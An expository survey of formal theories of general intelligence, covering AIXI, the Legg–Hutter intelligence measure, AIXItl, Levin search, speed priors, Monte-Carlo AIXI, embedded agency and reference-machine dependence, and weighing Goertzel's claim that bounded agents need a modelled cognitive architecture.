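# Cognitive architecture in formal models of general intelligence under limited computation

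## The generic agent model and the claim that it is not enough

Mathematical theories of general intelligence mostly describe an agent from the outside, by what it receives, what it can do, and how well it performs in many different environments. The most developed of them centres on AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler ones given more weight. But no computer can run AIXI, and proofs about it do not carry over to animals, people and programs, which have to choose their actions with finite time and memory.

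In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2018, first online in 2017), Ben Goertzel claims that to prove or predict anything about an agent under a limit on computation, a theory probably has to model the agent's internal structure: the basic items of its thought, the memory that holds them, and how they interact. Other theorists count the agent's computation without specifying its internal structure. This disagreement is about what a theory needs, which is a separate question from how to build an intelligent machine.

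### Agents and environments

Both camps start from the same picture. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action $a$, the environment returns an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ (a number that tells the agent how well things are going), and the next round begins. The record of all this is the history:

$$a_1\,o_1\,r_1\,a_2\,o_2\,r_2\ldots$$

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) let the environment move first, so their histories begin with an observation, but this order makes no substantive difference.

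They illustrate the generic agent model with a game. In each round, two fifty-cent coins are tossed, and the player guesses before they land whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is the two coins, worth a dollar, if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time and a guess of 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time, so the best plan is always to guess 1. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, a guess of 2 does better, and a player who keeps count of the results will eventually notice this.

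A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, from its history. In the second case, $\pi(a_t \mid a_1 o_1 r_1 \ldots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1})$ is the probability of action $a_t$ given everything that happened before round $t$. The environment, written $\mu$, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward from the history and the latest action. For the coin game with fair coins, "always guess 1" is a complete policy, and the table of halves and quarters above is nearly a complete environment.

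The model fixes only inputs, outputs and rewards, so one can call it a generic agent definition. Legg and Hutter stress how little it rules out. The policy $\pi$ could be an algorithm, a function that no computer can calculate, or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) is slightly more specific and models the policy as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer) with a private work tape. Even there, the definition does not mark one part of the tape as long-term memory and another as a plan.

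### The universal prior and the AIXI rule

An agent that knew its environment would only have to calculate. The hard case is the unknown environment, and there the agent needs some way to weigh the possibilities before the evidence comes in. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964. Treat every computable environment as a live hypothesis, write each as a program, and give shorter programs more weight. This weighting is the universal prior. In symbols, a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight

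$$2^{-\ell(q)}$$

so each further bit halves it. A program twenty bits longer than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the universal prior with an intelligence-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for $k$ from 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the data, so the universal prior keeps both, but it gives much more weight to "double $k$" because that rule takes fewer bits to write down. If the next number is 58, the doubling rule is eliminated and the longer formula remains.

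AIXI joins this prior to ordinary planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the action rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the reference machine, the universal computer on which program lengths are measured, and $q$ is a program for it that might be the environment. The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The sum of their weights is the weight of that entire course of events. Because the course includes the past, a program that has already made a wrong prediction contributes nothing, and the agent learns only by eliminating programs in this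 way.

The square bracket contains the total reward from the current round $k$ to the final round $m$. Each $\sum_{or}$ averages over what the environment might return in one round, and each $\max_a$ represents the agent then taking its best available action. The two alternate because the agent sees each result before it acts again, much as a chess player plans a reply to each move the opponent might make. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action that achieves the best total, whereas $\max$ would return the total itself. The formula needs no separate term for chance because a noisy environment, such as the coin game, is a mixture of deterministic ones.

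The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes AIXI as an ideal scientist who begins with every possible world and rules worlds out as results arrive, while also trying to get as much reward as possible. It adds that AIXI is a formal model of the goal and far from a blueprint. Hutter similarly calls AIXI more a definition than an algorithm. Running all the programs would take unlimited time, and no procedure can tell in general which of them will ever finish.

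### One scale for every agent

The same prior turns into a measure of intelligence if one uses it to weight environments in an examination. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The measure scores the agent across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. To keep the sums finite, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game would need smaller prizes to qualify, for instance half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on.

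Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played championship chess, scores very low on this scale. Chess is one environment with a modest weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of observations, actions and the rewards that followed scores higher, because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. AIXI scores highest of all, which is no surprise, as Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the equations for AIXI. (The order of agents lower down can change with the choice of reference machine.)

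Because one definition covers every possible agent, a theorem about all policies needs no survey of how minds work. The upper bound on $\Upsilon$, for example, holds for brains and computers alike. Researchers still rely on this generality. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy for a weighted mixture of environments and then builds a new universal agent on the same foundation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, treat AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They also grant that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable and that practical algorithms that scale have been hard to derive from the theory. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide a design for a combustion engine.

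### What a policy leaves out

Suppose two players of the coin game follow the same policy of guessing whichever number of heads has come up most often so far. One keeps three running totals and adds 1 to one of them after each round. The other keeps the full record and recounts it from the first toss every time. At the millionth round, the first player still does a single addition, while the second reads through a million entries. They have the same $\pi$, and therefore the same $\Upsilon$, so the generic model does not distinguish them. This is because running time is a property of a particular program on a particular machine, not of the function it computes.

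Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computation out of their definition of intelligence. They call the mention of limited resources in several earlier definitions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if these limits are a fact about the world, every real agent already faces them, so the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they used so much computation. We also wouldn't rate a rat with human abilities as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

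This is a fair argument about the word "intelligence", but it does not advance the theory of bounded agents. Legg and Hutter themselves consider achieving the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of the field, and that ratio cannot be studied with a model that leaves out computation.

A theory of such agents therefore has to add to $\pi$ at least a program, a machine to run it on, and a penalty for each step and each unit of storage. A cognitive architecture adds much more. It specifies the fixed parts of a mind, which are its memory systems, its processes and the links between them, and the mind's knowledge changes within this structure.

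Soar, which Allen Newell, John Laird and their colleagues began to develop in the 1980s, is a standard example. It keeps a description of the present situation in a working memory and its skills in a long-term memory of if-then rules. In each cycle, Soar uses the rules that match the situation to propose and compare possible steps, then takes one. When the rules don't settle the choice, Soar works on how to choose as a smaller problem. It then stores the solution as a new rule, so that it need not solve the same problem again. The architecture consists of the two memories and the cycle, which stay fixed while the rules differ from task to task and grow with experience.

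AIXI has nothing of the kind. It stores its whole history. Hutter expects reasoning and the various types of memory to emerge from the one-line rule, though he conceded that nobody had yet explored how the types of memory would emerge.

### The 2017 claim

Goertzel asks whether any general principles apply to every system that achieves advanced general intelligence with feasible computing resources. Psychology and neuroscience offer little help, in Goertzel's view, because they study humans and other animals almost exclusively. The mathematical theory deals mainly with agents that use impossible amounts of computation, and it is seldom clear which design principles of practical projects are general. Goertzel therefore adds structure to the generic model in stages. The decisive stage introduces "cognits", atomic cognitions that sit in a memory and act on its other contents, so that the model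 now describes a particular kind of agent. Goertzel writes that such added detail is "probably necessary in order to say anything useful" about how a system can be generally intelligent with limited computing power.

Goertzel hedges the sentence twice, with "probably" and an opening "it seems to us currently", and offers no proof of it. The paper presents its formalism as a hopeful step towards interesting theorems. The claim's meaning also depends heavily on the word "useful", which the paper does not define. The claim can be read in at least three ways, and different evidence bears on each.

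In its strongest form, the claim is that nobody can prove a useful theorem about bounded agents without assuming an architecture. A single counterexample would refute this, and there are candidates. Hutter had already constructed a version of AIXI with caps on program length and running time, and proved it superior, by an ordering defined for the purpose, to any other agent under the same caps. The proof assumes nothing about how the rival programs organise their work. A defender of the claim can reply that the construction is far too slow to be useful, but the dispute is then about what counts as useful. Goertzel's own work also poses a difficulty for the claim. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) restates an earlier measure that divides an agent's performance by the resources it consumes. The formula includes no architecture, and although a measure is not a theorem,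 this one is hard to dismiss as useless.

A weaker claim is that assuming an architecture makes the theory more informative. This is partly a matter of logic, since whatever holds for all agents also holds for those with a Soar-like memory, and some further results hold only for them. But the theory then covers fewer agents, and if real agents lack the parts it assumes, the additional theorems apply to none of them. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, acknowledge both the benefit and the limitation. They argue that getting beyond very abstract principles takes specific formal assumptions about the kind of system under study. Yet they write that the value of their own favourite assumption, a memory in the form of a hypergraph (a network whose links can join more than two items), is not yet clear for modelling all human-like intelligence.

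The quoted sentence concerns what one can *say* about capable bounded agents. It does not imply that somebody must design their architecture. Nobody designed the brain, yet a good theory of it may still have to describe its parts. People have also often built things that worked long before anyone understood the principles, as Goertzel and Monroe observe. A successful machine with no hand-designed memories or reasoning processes would therefore be strong evidence against the idea that such an agent needs a designed architecture, but both claims about theory could still be true. Goertzel and Monroe expect many different approaches to general intelligence to work, and even Goertzel, after decades spent on designed architectures, calls that route "highly viable" without claiming it is the only one.

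## What happens to AIXI when time and memory are limited

Running all the programs in AIXI's formula would take forever, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no other method can arrive at the same actions.

### Why no program can choose AIXI's actions

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. A second program, a contrary environment, could then run the first to compute AIXI's next action. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes the computed actions, and a reward of 1 in every round once the agent has taken any other action. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior includes it as a hypothesis with some initial weight $w > 0$.

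In this environment AIXI earns nothing round after round, so its estimate of its own future reward if it carries on sinks towards zero and eventually falls below $w$. But the contrary environment has predicted every round correctly, so its weight is still at least $w$, and under that hypothesis any change of behaviour would earn the full reward. AIXI therefore values a change at $w$ or more. Because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward, it should change course, but by construction it never does. This contradiction shows that the supposed program cannot exist.

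A computer can approach some uncomputable quantities by repeatedly improving a guess. The guess eventually gets as close as one likes to the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter call such quantities limit computable, and they argue that an ideal agent that is not even limit computable is useless as a guide to practice. AIXI with an unlimited future, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit computable, at least on some reference machines.

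One cause is ties between actions. Even if the expected rewards of two actions agree to the thousandth decimal place, a program has to establish whether they are exactly equal, and no finite calculation can settle that. The other cause is that the original definition counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the world continues without further reward, the original rule picks the second action.

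Leike and Hutter remove both problems by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best and by counting rewards from histories that end. The modified agent is limit computable, which is an improvement, but someone who stops the calculation after a year still can't tell whether the current answer is any good.

### AIXItl

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) introduced Hutter's solution, which caps the programs that choose the agent's actions. Hutter also worked out the more obvious approach of capping the environments, but found it useless in practice. That approach keeps only the environments that a program of at most $l$ bits can simulate in $t$ steps, and plans as before. The planning still branches at every future round, and the guarantee covers only rivals that plan by the same brute force. Such a guarantee has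 little value in chess, for example, because a brute-force player with a reasonable time allowance plays very badly.

Hutter therefore limited the length and computation time of the policies. Each candidate is a program of at most $l$ bits that reads the history in each round and, within $t$ steps, outputs an action and a number $w$, which estimates its expected total reward from then on. Simply following the candidate with the highest $w$ would be unreliable, because a worthless program could output a very large number.

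So a candidate counts only if there is a proof that it never overbids: $w$ must never exceed the reward it would earn on average under the universal prior. That average is uncomputable, but a program can approximate it from below. If the program stops after a fixed number of steps and bids the value it has reached, the bid cannot be too high. Candidates that provably never overbid therefore exist, and with enough time their bids come arbitrarily close to the best achievable value.

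The resulting agent is called AIXI*tl*, after its two caps, and it works as follows.

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and read each one as a proof in a fixed system of logic. Collect the programs for which one of these strings proves that the program never overbids.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Allow each remaining program $t$ steps per round. If it has not answered by then, set its bid to 0 and its action to anything at all.
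4. In each round, run all the remaining programs on the history so far and take the action of the highest bidder.
5. Add the environment's response to the history and return to step 4.

The programs keep their working memory from one round to the next, so they can build up a table or a plan over several rounds. Hutter remarks that probably no practically interesting AI system lacks this ability.

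Hutter proved that in every possible history AIXItl bids at least as high as any candidate with a short enough proof that its bids never exceed its expected reward. Such bids are guaranteed minimums, so a higher bid guarantees more expected reward. But the caps apply to each candidate, and AIXItl runs all of them, so it outperforms agents limited to $t$ steps by using far more than $t$ steps itself. The theorem therefore does not identify a boundedly optimal program, meaning the best program for a given computer.

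The cost per action follows directly from step 4. There are $2^l$ strings of $l$ bits (and about twice as many if one includes the shorter ones), and each may use $t$ steps:

$$\text{steps per action}\;\approx\;2^{l}\cdot t$$

Let $l$ be 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, which is too short for a candidate program to do much. Let $t$ be one million steps. Since $2^{100}$ is about $1.27\times10^{30}$, one action takes up to $1.27\times10^{36}$ steps. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need up to $1.27\times10^{18}$ seconds, or roughly 40 billion years, which is about three times the age of the universe.

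Faster computers hardly help, because each doubling of speed lets AIXItl search programs only one bit longer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Even if AIXItl benefited from all of that growth, its maximum program length would increase by little more than three bits a year, and going from 100 bits to one kilobyte would take over two thousand years.

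The proof test eliminates some candidates, which may reduce the computation per action, but the test itself takes even more computation. A proof about a program has to contain the program, so $l_P$ must be well above $l$. Checking all the strings takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. For proofs of 1,000 bits this is about $10^{307}$ steps, which AIXItl must complete before its first action.

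The test also excludes programs that act well but cannot justify their choices by a provable bid, or whose shortest proof exceeds $l_P$. Candidates must also be able to take over from one another at any point, which Hutter compares to continuing a stranger's game of chess.

AIXItl holds up as a counterexample to the strongest version of Goertzel's claim, since its theorem requires no architecture beyond the bids and the retained memory. But the theorem shows only that an agent with enough computing power to run every short program can do about as well as the best of them, provided that the best program's worth can be proved. Hutter calls the idea of running all programs elementary, likening it to monkeys at typewriters, and regards the rule for choosing among them as the real contribution.

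### When the constant decides everything

The factor $2^l$ does not depend on the length of the history or the difficulty of the task, so computer scientists call it a constant. Theorists often drop constants because they study how running time grows with problem size. Two general search procedures show how much running time this can hide.

Leonid Levin published Levin search in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the available time, and checks every output until one passes. If some program of $\ell$ bits can find and check an answer in a certain time, Levin search needs at most $2^{\ell}$ times as long. It is therefore as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. For a 100-bit program that takes one second, Levin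 search could take up to $4\times10^{22}$ years.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the multiplying factor to 5. The procedure starts from any program that solves the problem, however slowly, or even from a bare specification of it. A tenth of the computing time goes to listing proofs, in search of other programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time limit. Another tenth goes to working out what those limits are for the input at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. For every program $p$ with a provable time limit $t_p$, the whole procedure finishes on input $x$ within

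$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the limit, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ do not depend on $x$. Nobody needs to know $p$ in advance. If there is an undiscovered fast method for multiplying matrices, and somebody could in principle prove that it works, this procedure already matches it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices.

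"Large enough" can mean larger than any matrix that could exist. Hutter's estimate of $c_p$ is roughly $40\cdot2^{\lambda+1}\cdot\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, this is about $10^{309}$ steps. The schoolbook method multiplies two $n\times n$ matrices in fewer than $2n^3$ steps, so it takes fewer steps than that unless the matrices have more than about $10^{103}$ rows. The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. On any matrix that could exist, Hutter's procedure would most likely run the schoolbook method it was given, up to five times more slowly.

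Hutter acknowledges that the constants are tremendous and offers the result partly as a warning about the notation that hides them. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2002) illustrates why constant factors matter by observing that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final may be only a constant factor slower than the winner. He adds that constants above $2^{500}$ do not make sense within this universe. Hutter points out, however, that researchers have applied Levin search successfully to hard learning problems when they used it carefully.

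In the same paper, Hutter proves that every problem of this kind has a single program that is about as fast as any provable rival, for large enough inputs, and also about as short as any. He concludes that searching for longer programs saves "at most a finite number of computation steps". By this measure, everything that evolution built into the brain or that an engineer builds into an architecture yields only a finite saving, but a finite saving can amount to billions of years. Because the theory ignores constants, it cannot measure the benefit of an architecture, so it provides no evidence that architecture is unimportant.

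Hutter accepts that, in practice, designers should supply special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them, to reduce the computing burden. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out. The robot cannot learn from experience that it should have recharged, because it stops working the first time it fails to, so it needs some abilities built in.

### Speed priors and working approximations

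A less drastic remedy is to change the prior. The universal prior penalises a hypothesis for its length but not for its running time, so a short program that takes longer than the age of the universe to predict tomorrow's weather keeps its full weight. Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that penalises both. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied Schmidhuber's version and a simpler one of their own, which gives a string of data $x$ the weight

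$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ that prints $x$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits and $t(p,x)$ is the time it takes to print $x$. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length, so a program that is a million times faster than another can be twenty bits longer and still start with about the same weight.

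Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor with this prior learns well when the source of the data can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If the source involves no chance, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictions. If it does involve chance, the predictor's extra loss over $n$ predictions, compared with a predictor that knows the source, is at most of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$.

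The prior is also computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but the known method for the new version takes doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential), and the one for Schmidhuber's takes exponential time. Filan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method exists for either in general. Schmidhuber's version can be computed in polynomial time when the data come from a fast program that doesn't use chance, but nobody had shown that it predicts well when the data involve chance.

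A speed prior takes computation into account without assuming any architecture, but the running time in its formula is that of the hypotheses about the world, not of the agent. The prior in effect assumes that whatever produces the data needs little computation, which may be wrong for the chemistry of large biological molecules, one of Hutter's examples. The agent's own computing needs are separate, and Genewein and colleagues still describe versions of AIXI with a speed prior as impractical.

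*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng et al., 2009) presented the first version of AIXI that ran with a feasible amount of computation. It divided the AIXI rule into learning, which predicts what the environment will do, and planning, which searches through possible futures, and replaced each part with a method that needs less computation.

Exact planning has to follow every possible future. In the coin game of the previous section, three guesses and three possible results make nine continuations per round, so planning twenty rounds ahead means examining $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, futures. Veness and colleagues instead use a planner that simulates a limited number of futures, stores the average reward found along each branch of a search tree, and samples the branches that look promising more often. With enough samples, the averages approach the true values.

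For learning, context trees replace the set of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit of the history from the most recent bits, up to a fixed depth. The method combines the predictions of a large family of trees that use different context lengths, and the work per bit grows only in proportion to the maximum depth.

Neither the memory nor the planning method of Veness and colleagues' agent follows from the AIXI formula. Fixing the memory's depth means assuming that whatever matters for the next observation happened recently. If the decisive clue lies further back, no amount of computing will recover it. Veness and colleagues proved that the agent's predictions become accurate if its family of models contains a good model of the environment. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of family, which is a decision about structure. The agent ran, and gave encouraging results on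 a range of small tasks, because its designers had given it a particular kind of memory and a particular way of planning.

A recent experiment helps to separate the two contributions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents an agent that does no planning. It predicts the total reward over the next few rounds for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally picks at random to explore. The experiment compared a version built with context trees to the agent of Veness and colleagues on three small tasks: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable habit, a poker game with three cards, and finding a goal on a four-by-four grid. With trees of the same depth and the same wall-clock time, the agent without a planner earned more reward on all three tasks.

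When time is short, the benefits of planning by sampling may not justify the computation on tasks of this size. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the experimenters reduced the planner's samples on the grid task to keep the running time manageable. With orders of magnitude more computation, the planning agent can play these games optimally. Both agents used context trees, so the experiment does not measure how much the trees contributed. Three toy games are also little evidence of how the agents would perform in harder environments.

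### An agent outside its own picture of the world

AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player. A real agent is part of its world, so its memory can fail, its processor uses power, and its surroundings change while it computes.

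The most direct fix is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, including actions, as if a single program had generated all of it. Wyeth and Hutter use the name "joint AIXI" for the agent that plans with the resulting beliefs. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails.

Wyeth and Hutter examined joint AIXI in a very simple environment that copies the agent's action. The reward is 1 if the action was 1 and 0 if the action was 0. A person would notice this rule within a few rounds, but for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's beliefs never settle on it, and the probability it assigns to the entire run of correct copies shrinks to zero. For the same actions, ordinary AIXI keeps this probability above a fixed positive level, because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses and always predicts correctly.

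Ordinary AIXI takes the agent's actions as given and tests a hypothesis only by how well it predicts the world's responses. In the joint version, the agent's actions also count as evidence, so a hypothesis that predicts them well can gain weight even if it predicts the world's responses poorly.

The failure may never occur in practice. The sequence of actions that causes it is uncomputable, and the proof treats the actions as if an adversary had picked them. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 partly fixes the failure, because the joint predictor then eventually learns any computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with chance, but the question is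 open.

A deeper repair uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will output, even when that program consults the same oracle. It avoids paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave such an oracle both to AIXI and to the environments it considers. This makes the agent and its hypotheses equally powerful, so a world that contains the agent can be one of the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach. At least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a computer could in principle approach the resulting agent's behaviour.

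*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work and on Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own policy. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses even when it contains other agents of the same kind. Without these oracles, two agents that try to predict each other can fall into an endless regress.

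Self-prediction changes how such agents behave. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same program must each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. An agent defects if it treats the other's choice as independent of its own. An agent like those Meulemans and colleagues describe can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it can cooperate.

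None of this reduces the computation the agent needs. A computer can only approach a reflective oracle in the limit, with no bound on the time it takes, and Wyeth and Hutter identify unbounded computation as the serious limitation of reflective AIXI. The oracle determines which worlds an agent can represent, but an agent with a hypothesis for every world, including its own, may still be unable to evaluate any of them before it has to act.

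Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) builds in limits on time and memory by describing agents that the environment itself computes, to varying degrees. In the most general version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the world. Its memory takes up room on the tape and its thinking consists of the machine's steps, so the model needs no separate rule about time or storage. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but the model assumes so little that they are "not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence".

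This doubt resembles Goertzel's claim, and it is more credible because Hutter, who invented AIXI, shares it. A model can include every physical limit on an agent and still be too general to yield useful conclusions. But the missing assumptions could be about the environment, the goal or the resources that computation uses just as easily as about memories and cognitive processes.

### What a limit theory can guide

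Defenders of AIXI reply that a theory of the ideal case does not have to be a design. Genewein and colleagues use a comparison with thermodynamics to admit the gap between theory and practice, but the same comparison can also defend the theory. Thermodynamics shows, for example, that an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work. Engineers who know this limit can reject a design that promises 60 per cent, and they know that a higher top temperature would raise the limit.

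Veness and colleagues defend AIXI in a similar way, as a principle that defines the best behaviour when computation is unlimited and so helps people design practical algorithms. Their own agent is a fair example, since they used AIXI's division into learning and planning to decide what to approximate. Hutter points to an earlier success, in which researchers scaled Solomonoff's theory of prediction down to the minimum description length principle, a practical method that prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. He suggests that AIXI could similarly be a "supermodel" from which people derive specialised models.

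Nobody can calculate AIXI's score, so nobody can say how far a real agent falls short of it. For an engine, by contrast, an engineer can calculate the limit from two temperatures and then measure the shortfall. Genewein and colleagues also concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

The limit on engines also concerns fuel, which engineers want to save, while AIXI's limit concerns data and leaves out computing time. Hutter regards separating data from computing time as a key insight behind the theory, but his own example of RSA encryption shows that a task can need little data and still take a lot of computing time. In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a public number, but reading it requires that number's two prime factors. The instruction "find the factors, then decrypt" is very short, so AIXI needs hardly any data to learn it, and in this sense decryption is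 easy for AIXI. RSA is secure only because finding the factors takes too long on a finite computer.

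## Measuring intelligence relative to particular environments, goals and costs

AIXI's prior and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence both give an environment more weight the shorter its program is, but the program's length depends on the choice of reference machine. On a machine with a built-in chess instruction, a program for chess could be a few bits long, while on a plain Turing machine it would be far longer. The usual defence of both is the invariance theorem, which limits how much a change of machine can alter program lengths.

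### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, $U$ and $U'$. Since $U$ can imitate any computer, some program makes $U$ run programs for $U'$. Put this translator in front of the shortest $U'$ program for an object $x$, and the result is a program for $x$ on $U$. If $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ on $U$, and the translator is $c$ bits long, then

$$K_U(x)\le K_{U'}(x)+c$$

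A second translator gives the same result in the other direction. If $c$ is the length of the longer translator, the two program lengths differ by at most $c$ bits for every $x$.

The choice of machine matters little for prediction in the long run. On a deterministic sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes a number of mistakes at most proportional to the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

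When hypotheses are short, the constant can matter more than the difference between their lengths. Suppose $c$ is 200 bits, or 25 characters of text, which would be very short for a translator. On $U$, hypothesis A is 20 bits long and hypothesis B is 50, so A starts with $2^{30}$ (about a billion) times the weight of B. On $U'$, A could be 90 bits long and B only 10. Both changes are within the 200 bits the theorem allows, but B now has $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) times the weight of A. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the lengths differ by more than 400 bits, because A can grow by 200 bits while B shrinks by 200.

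Data often decide between hypotheses, because one that predicts wrongly is ruled out. But the doubling rule and the longer formula both fit 2, 4, 6, 8, so the choice of machine determines whether the next guess is 10 or 58. Goertzel and Monroe accept that the details of a complexity measure stop mattering for very large objects, but point out that real intelligence always works at the "medium scale".

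In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) showed how far the choice of machine can distort an intelligence score. For any environment, one can build a machine on which that environment's program is the single digit 1 and every other working program starts with twenty-one zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have a weight of less than one millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue outscores every agent that is clearly worse at chess, however versatile that agent is.

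Weighting all environments equally does not give a useful measure. Hibbard proved that every agent gets the same score when equal weight is given to all environments that have a given finite number of states and never return to an earlier state. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 at some point, another is identical up to that point and gives 0, so past experience does not help an agent predict what comes next. A useful measure has to give more weight to environments in which the past helps to predict the future.

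Hibbard also questions whether a measure of intelligence should give simple environments more weight. In prediction, a program is a possible answer, and shorter ones are better. In the Legg–Hutter measure, the programs are the environments used to test an agent, and longer ones are harder, so perhaps they deserve more weight. But weight can't keep increasing with program length, because the weights of infinitely many environments can have a finite sum only if they eventually shrink towards zero.

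### Bad priors

A predictor learns the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this difference to show that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable policy. In the coin game, this could be "always guess 0", which wins a quarter of the time with fair coins, when "always guess 1" would win half. The construction adds a hypothesis under which the world behaves as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. This hypothesis gets a hundred times the weight of the ordinary prior. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the mixture is a legitimate universal prior.

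As long as the agent guesses 0, the trap and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. AIXI learns from watching the coins that they are fair, but it never learns what happens if it guesses 1. On a scale where the highest possible reward is 1, it values a different guess at less than 0.01, because that guess can earn a reward only if there is no trap, which has a probability of 1 in 101. It values guessing 0 at about 0.25, so it guesses 0 forever. It would try something else only if the reward it expected from guessing 0 fell to around 0.01.

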